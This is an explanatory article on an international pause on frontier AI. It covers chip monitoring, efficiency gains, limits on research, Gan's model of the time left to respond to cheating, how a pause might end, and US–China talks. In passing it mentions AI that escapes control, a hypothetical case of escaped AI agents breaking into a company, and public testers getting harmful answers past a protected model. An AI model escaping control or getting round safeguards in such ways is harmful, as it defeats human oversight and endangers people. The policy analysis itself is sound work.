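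Each government would have to punish its own companies and researchers severely enough to deter them from breaking the pause. A government that broke the agreement could face closer monitoring, sanctions and the loss of its AI hardware. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres, and they could do the same to a country that had never joined. That threat might stop a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

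Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% would probably want a much milder agreement.

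### Methods that need fewer chips

The biggest difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, which would bring it to one twenty-seventh after three years. The table applies that rate to the draft's limits.

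| Years after the agreement starts | Cluster that can do what 10,000 H100s could at the start | Cluster that can do what 16 H100s could at the start | Time for 16 H100s to match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 16 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3,333 | 5.3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1,111 | 1.8 | 81 days |
| 3 | 370 | 0.6 | 27 days |

Within three years, a cluster would shrink from a size that intelligence agencies could probably have found to one they might easily miss. To keep the original two-year margin, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and do not think governments should monitor those even if they could.

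Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than before. That would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find more clusters, including smaller ones.

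Nuclear inspectors' counts stay useful for much longer than counts of AI chips would. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, and a missile that inspectors counted one year was just as dangerous the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. AI inspectors could count chips just as accurately, but each year they would learn less from the count about what those chips could produce.

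### Checking limits on research

To slow these gains, the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, could continue. The boundary would be hard to draw, because work on a particular use can also advance general-purpose models. The transformer, for example, came out of work on machine translation.

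Research is much harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Officials could interview researchers or station auditors inside companies. If both governments trusted it, an AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could examine declared training runs for unfamiliar methods, to stop anyone from using a secret discovery on the largest clusters. People doing research in secret would also have trouble testing their ideas, because many methods that work in small experiments fail at larger scale.

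Inspectors might have to keep track of tens of thousands of people, a large but not impossible number. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, even with 10% of the effort remaining, the operations needed would fall by only 28% in three years, instead of 96%. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and the gains might not slow that much if AI did more of the research.

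Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automated research would make it worse. A project run mostly by AI would need few people, so it would have few potential whistleblowers. That is a good reason to reach an agreement before AI can do most research without help. Scher also warns that governments could use the monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

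### The time left to respond to cheating

Detecting that one country has broken a pause helps only if the other country still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time changes during a pause.

In one scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

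Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in ability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has far more computing power. It could catch up in 8.6 months if it started cheating after one year of the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps waiting, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other finds out in time, it resumes development, because 1 is better than 0.6, and both get 1. Let *p* be the chance that it finds out in time. Cheating is then worth 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, which is no better than the 2.5 from complying once *p* reaches about 32%.

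Inspectors do not need to be very reliable, but they have to work faster when there is less time to respond, which costs more. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would detect a cheating country. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so at the price Gan assumes, neither will pay for a rate above 0.056 a month.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (detections a month) | Would both countries pay? |
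|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The cost of monitoring becomes too high just before month 19 of a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until about month 32, but if it cost twice as much, cooperation could not start. At the original cost, a commitment to do equal amounts of safety research would extend cooperation to about month 25, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. Closer rivals have less time, and if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months and no agreement would work at the original cost.

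Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that more chips leave less time to respond does not depend on those choices, but it does assume that the follower can secretly use its growing computing power. If inspectors were watching nearly all of its chips, the follower would have to rely on hidden ones and would take longer to catch up.

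In the model, cheating also benefits the cheater only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after restarting on schedule. A high risk of catastrophe can weaken deterrence. When Gan used the risks from the scenario behind the example, in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader preferred to keep waiting for the first six months even after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart was not believable during that time.

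One remedy is to limit the number of new chips. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the governing council cap yearly chip production. But a strict cap would limit how many people could use existing models.

### How a pause would end

Before agreeing to a pause, governments would want to know how it could end. Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None had specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their rules on ending dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

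A fixed end date for a pause is easy to check, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race. If the pause instead ended after a long enough period without AI accidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause one. A good safety record with limited models would also be weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe.

Ending the pause when experts judge AI safe enough would fit its purpose better, but the experts would need tests they could trust. Finke describes testers who spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. None got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened a public challenge, several people did so within five days.

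Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries could not agree on them in time, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice.

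The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and makes leaving much harder. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. If the United States or China left, it would probably be to use those clusters, so it would be unlikely to comply. Finke's easier exit would make signing more attractive but give the remaining countries less time to prepare. In Gan's example, cooperation could not last nearly five years without cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power.

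### What the United States and China have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. His two-day summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

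Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the US and China to have a channel for quickly warning each other when one of their models is involved in a serious incident. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, a quick warning might stop China from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the US government. But the channel would not help either country detect cheating on a pause, because it relies on each government to report its own incidents.

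Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They have not published any details. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

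Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path to their agreement. Early on, the two countries would set up secure communication channels, tell each other in advance about major training runs, and confidentially disclose the location and capacity of their data centres. Binding limits would come later. Both governments could take the early steps without committing to a pause. They could also start developing better ways to check each other's chips now, since most of the methods will take years.
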